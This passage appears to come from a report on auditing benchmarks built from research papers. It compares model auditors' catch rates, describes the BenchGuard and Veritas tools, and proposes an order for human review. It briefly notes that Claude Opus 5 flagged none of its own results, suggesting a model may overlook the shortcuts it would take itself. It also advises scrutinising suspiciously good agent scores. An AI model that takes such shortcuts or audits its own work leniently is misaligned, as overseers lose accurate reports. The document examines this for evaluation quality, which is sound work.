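| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |

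Claude Opus 5 found nothing wrong with its own results, but GPT-5.6-sol flagged 43 of them. GPT-5.6-sol could have been too strict, but about nine in ten of its flags were correct in the sample that people checked, so it is unlikely that all 43 were false alarms. Claude Opus 5 also flagged many of Sonnet 4.6's results, so it wasn't simply favoring its own developer's models. A model may overlook the shortcuts it would take itself. Whatever the cause, a builder shouldn't rely on the same model to produce the reference results and to audit them.

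### What an auditor saves and what it misses

People found 33 invalid outcomes among the 409 that came from unrepaired code, or about 8%. The GPT-5.6-sol auditor caught 26 of the 33 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 376 valid ones. At the same rates, 1,000 outcomes would include 80 invalid ones, and the auditor would produce roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
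| Invalid | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| Valid | 7 | 913 | 920 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A person would have to review 70 outcomes instead of 1,000, and 63 of the 70 would be invalid. With Claude Opus 5 as the auditor, people would review about 58, and the number of invalid outcomes missed would rise to about 32.

The 17 missed outcomes are hard to find because they are scattered among 930 that the auditor accepted. A builder who checked 100 accepted outcomes at random would find about two of them on average, and roughly one time in six would find none. The builder can use such a check to learn that the auditor misses too much, but it would leave most of the missed outcomes unfound. A second auditor would help only if it caught cases that the first one missed.

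These rates are less certain than 818 outcomes would normally make them, because the outcomes come from only eight papers. Results from the same paper often share code, so one mistake can invalidate several outcomes at once. An invalid result matters more in an answer key, where it affects every agent that attempts the task, than in the output of an agent under test, where it distorts one score.

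### Finding faults in the task itself

A different kind of audit looks for contradictions among a task's own files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model the task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment details. In a single call, the model works out what the task requires, checks each part and merges findings that have the same cause. Simple programs also look for mechanical errors. BenchGuard doesn't need to run the task, though it can use an agent's solution as evidence.

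In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, Tu and colleagues found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. The instructions for one task named a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times per second, but the reference solution read one sampled 100 times per second. Another task asked for drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for their ordinary names. Several rounds of human review, involving nine subject experts, had missed both defects.

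A second test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The full benchmark had been independently reviewed before publication, but experts who re-examined these 50 tasks revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues, and five models together identified 20 of them exactly. The audit cost less than $15, or about 30 cents per task.

At that price, a builder has little reason to skip such an audit, but its false-alarm rate is uncertain. Tu and colleagues measure how many of BenchGuard's findings match known issues. A finding that matches none of them could be a false alarm or a real fault that the experts overlooked. The 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench are not a complete list either, since they came from the audit itself. A builder should therefore treat the findings as a list for a person to check, as Tu and colleagues intend.

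They say people miss such faults because creators become attached to their own solutions and forget which choices they never wrote down. The HEAL instructions fit this explanation because they don't specify how to pair the position and rotation errors. A fresh reader can notice the gap more easily than someone who knows how the original script works.

Another tool, Veritas, runs a study's procedures, repairs its code and assesses its claims. Wang, Meng and colleagues tested whether the repaired code helped a later agent with 45 CORE-Bench tasks. The agent solved 28 with the original code, 31 with the code and repair notes from Veritas, and 33 with a ReproBridge package. These results suggest the repairs are useful, but they don't measure how often Veritas assesses a paper's claims correctly.

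### Where to spend human time

The faults found so far suggest an order of work in which models search widely and people concentrate on the cases that need judgement.

1. **Test the checks.** A person chooses faults to plant, such as the old loss submitted as the new one or image labels left in the file names. A program then confirms that the checks catch them. This comes first because every later step relies on the checks, and faulty ones were among the commonest problems in RSI-Forge.

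2. **Audit the files.** Models from at least two developers compare the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. A person reads every serious finding.

3. **Read the instructions without the solution.** Someone who has not seen the reference code lists the choices left open. ReproBridge's agents recorded 932 ambiguities in 36 papers, or about 26 per paper, so the reader should concentrate on those that could change the score. If a rerun shows that a choice matters, the builder can settle it with the paper's author or state it in the instructions.

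4. **Study trial runs.** A strong agent attempts each task twice, first without the paper and then with instructions to follow its method. People read the records of runs with suspiciously good scores, and of runs that failed although the agent seemed to implement the whole method. They also check where the reference score came from. Most of the human time should go here, since this kind of work led the NatureBench builders to drop or repair nearly half of the tasks that reached their second round.

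5. **Ask a specialist two questions.** Would one obvious idea capture most of the possible gain, and does the simplified experiment still test the paper's problem? The specialist should see the trial results before answering. If there are too few specialists for every task, they can start with those that agents solved quickly and those that the builder simplified most.

6. **Sample the tasks that nobody flagged.** Two people independently examine a random selection, and the builder publishes the number of faults and the hours spent. If the sample reveals a recurring fault, a model can search the remaining tasks for it.

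As CORE-Bench's late-found grading errors suggest, people should return to the trial runs whenever a much stronger agent becomes available.
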